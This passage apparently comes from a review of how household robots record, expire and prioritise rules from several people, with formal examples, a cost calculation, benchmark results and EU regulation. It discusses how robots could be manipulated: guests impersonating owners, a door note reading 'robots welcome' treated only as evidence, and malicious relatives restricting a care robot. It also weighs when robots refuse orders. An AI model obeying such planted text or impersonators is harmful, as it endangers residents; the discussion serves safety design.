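Tsai and colleagues also propose a way to decide when a rule ends. For each rule, the robot would record the object it concerns, the evidence that it still applies and the evidence needed to lift it. In their example, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth, and someone interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later, a user asks it to wipe a pale chair. The folded cloth looks clean, and the task record may list it as cleaned, but the restriction remains without proof that it is clean. The robot should wash or inspect the cloth again or use another one. They suggest testing this by showing robots the same final scene after different cleaning histories and measuring how much paint reaches the fabric.

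A robot can end a rule about a physical condition, such as a spill, once its camera shows that the condition has gone. It can't end a rule that depends on what someone wants in this way, because a camera can't show whether the owner still cares about the rug. The next table uses illustrative entries to show how a robot might record four of the rules discussed so far.

| Rule | Set by | Who may loosen it | What ends or pauses it |
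|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the coffee spill | Anyone | Anyone who has mopped it up | A new view of a clean floor |
| Keep off the rug | Owner | Owner | The owner's instruction |
| Keep off the mat during workouts | The person exercising | The same person | Pauses after each workout |
| No peanuts for the father | Father or daughter | Neither by a casual remark | A deliberate change to his health record |

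A robot that keeps a rule until there is proof against it may avoid the site of a spill indefinitely, because it may never get close enough to see that someone has mopped it up. It needs to look again from a safe distance or ask after a day or two. This would also help with rules set by someone who has since moved out.

### When a guest asks for something in a barred room

Tsai and colleagues give the example of a homeowner who bars the robot from a room but lets guests ask it to fetch things from elsewhere. Suppose the owner has barred it from the study, and a guest asks it to bring a charger from there.

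The robot should treat this as a request for a charger, not as permission to enter the study. It first checks whether it can do the task within the owner's rule. If there is another charger in the kitchen, it brings that one. Otherwise it explains that it may not enter the study and offers to ask the owner. The guest's assurance that the owner won't mind is only a claim about permission, so the robot should not act on it. *LEASH* (2026), a safety system for robot planners, has a similar policy for written signs, under which text in the scene counts as evidence about the scene but never as authorisation. Under that policy, a note on the study door that reads "robots welcome" would not permit the robot to enter.

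If the owner agrees by phone, the robot needs an exception and not a new rule. The original rule, G(¬in_study), becomes

$$G(\text{in\_study} \rightarrow \text{permitted})$$

where "permitted" is true only from the owner's approval until the robot leaves the study with the charger. Tsai and colleagues stress that such an exception must not weaken other protections, so the robot still has to avoid a prized rug in the study on the way to the desk.

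Given the same request, CarryOn might instead send the robot into the study. If the ban is in the owner's file and the guest has given a name, CarryOn prompts its planner to use only the guest's facts. That is right for food, since the owner's diet shouldn't determine the guest's lunch, but rules about rooms and rugs belong in a household file that applies whoever is speaking.

The robot also has to identify who is speaking. CarryOn treats anyone who gives a name as that user until someone else gives a different name, so a guest could claim to be the owner. A voice or face check would make impersonation harder, and the robot could require confirmation on the owner's phone for changes to important rules.

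### Who may tighten a rule and who may loosen it

A robot can reduce the need for identity checks by treating stricter and looser rules differently. It could accept a change from anyone if the new failure set contains the old one,

$$\hat{\mathcal{F}}_{\text{new}} \supseteq \hat{\mathcal{F}}_{\text{old}}$$

and otherwise require someone with authority over the rule. A visitor who says "keep away from my bag" then gets immediate protection, but a visitor who says "you can drive over the rug" does not change anything. Some instructions do both. If a visitor says "avoid the blue mat, not the grey one", the robot can start avoiding the blue mat at once and keep off the grey one until the person who set that rule agrees.

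The argument for this asymmetry is that a wrong prohibition usually leaves some cleaning undone, while a wrong permission may injure someone. But if the robot obeys every prohibition, a four-year-old can disable it by telling it to stay out of every room. A visitor could disable it by accident, for example by barring it from the hall that leads to its charger.

An expiry time removes much of the problem. With the earlier illustrative costs, 20 for breaking a genuine rule and 1 a day for obeying a needless one, an unconfirmed rule that lasts an hour costs only 1/24 to obey. The robot should then obey if the chance $p$ that the rule is genuine satisfies

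$$20p > \tfrac{1}{24}(1-p), \quad \text{that is, if } p > \tfrac{1}{481} \approx 0.2\%$$

So the robot can obey almost any visitor for an hour and then ask a resident whether to keep the rule. It would also need to limit how often someone can repeat a rule, or the four-year-old could renew the ban every hour.

This calculation fails when someone depends on the robot. Barring a care robot from a bedroom tightens its constraints, but it may also keep food or an inhaler from the person inside. The person giving the order may even intend this. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a study of a family healthcare robot, warns that a malicious household member could manipulate a robot to control or harm someone. Tightening a constraint in a way that cuts off care should therefore require at least as much authority as loosening one, and the person receiving the care should be able to contest it.

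*Who Should I Believe?* also points out that relatives may change a robot's settings without other users knowing. The strict access controls used in factories may be impractical at home, and the study found little research on alternatives. At a minimum, the robot could keep a list of changes that every adult can read, and tell people when someone lifts a rule that protects them.

### When residents disagree

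Two prohibitions from different residents rarely conflict, because the robot can usually obey both. The harder case is when one resident prohibits something that another permits. For example, one flatmate is exercising and wants the robot to stay off the mat, while the other wants the living room vacuumed before guests arrive and tells the robot to ignore that rule.

Obeying the person at risk is more defensible than obeying whoever spoke last or whoever bought the robot. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) argues that an industrial robot has clearer grounds for refusing an order that endangers nearby workers than one that endangers only its operator, because the operator may accept the risk but the workers have not consented to it. Similarly, the person on the mat can waive the rule, but the flatmate can't waive it for them.

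This principle doesn't settle disputes about property or care. A couple who share a rug may disagree about whether it needs protecting, and until they agree, all the robot can do is follow the stricter rule. If an elderly man wants to eat something his daughter has forbidden, he is both the person at risk and the person asking. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* leaves open whether a machine should refuse a command when the user accepts the danger. If he is competent, the robot should probably warn him and respect his decision to eat an unhealthy pudding, but not a food that could kill him within minutes.

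Feng and colleagues tell their language model to ask for clarification when instructions conflict. This works when a single user has forgotten an earlier rule. With two users, the answer may depend on who is in the room, so the robot should ask the person who set the rule.

Current models have more trouble with several people than with one. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models as household robots in 750 simulated episodes, and every model scored lowest on the episodes designed around several people's needs. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 77% of those episodes and 83.5% of all episodes. When a person changed or withdrew a request during a task, the best models from each provider succeeded in about 88% of episodes on average. Negotiation was among the three weakest skills, which averaged between 63% and 68%.

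The models were better at following stated household customs, and GPT-6 Astra scored 85%. When Kim and colleagues reversed some customs, for example by having the robot serve children before their elders, models passed 56 of the 57 cases they had passed under the original custom, so they were following the family's rules rather than their own assumptions. But the simulator identified the speaker for each model, whereas a real robot would have to do this itself before deciding whose rule applies.

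### User rules and the manufacturer's limits

A user should be able to make a manufacturer's limit stricter but not looser. If the factory sets a minimum distance of half a metre from people, a wheelchair user may raise it to two metres, but nobody in the home may lower it to ten centimetres. Under the policy in *LEASH*, user approval does not override a hard safety constraint, and the planner must look for a safer way to achieve what the user wants before refusing.

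A stricter user rule can still conflict with a factory limit. If a child runs in front of a robot beside the heirloom rug, the robot may be able to avoid the child only by swerving onto the rug. It should swerve, because a person's safety matters more than a rug. The manufacturer has to set this priority in advance, because the robot will have no time to ask. It also has to tell the owner that a "never" rule has this exception.

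The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements that manufacturers must meet when they design and build machinery. It will replace a 2006 directive in January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio equipment directives. This probably excludes most robot vacuums, but a robot with arms that washes or feeds people is harder to classify as an appliance.

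For robots within its scope, the regulation counts a later change as a "substantial modification" only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. If a resident adds a no-go rule through a feature the manufacturer supplied, the change would normally meet neither of these conditions, whereas hacking the robot to remove its speed limit might meet both.

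A European Parliament summary says that third-party assessment is also required for machinery whose safety functions use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". A robot that adds a sentence to a list while its models stay the same seems unlikely to count as self-evolving. The system by Wu and colleagues seems more likely to, because it retrains both its rule selector and its Safety Inspector while in use. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to store household rules as separate records that people can read and delete.
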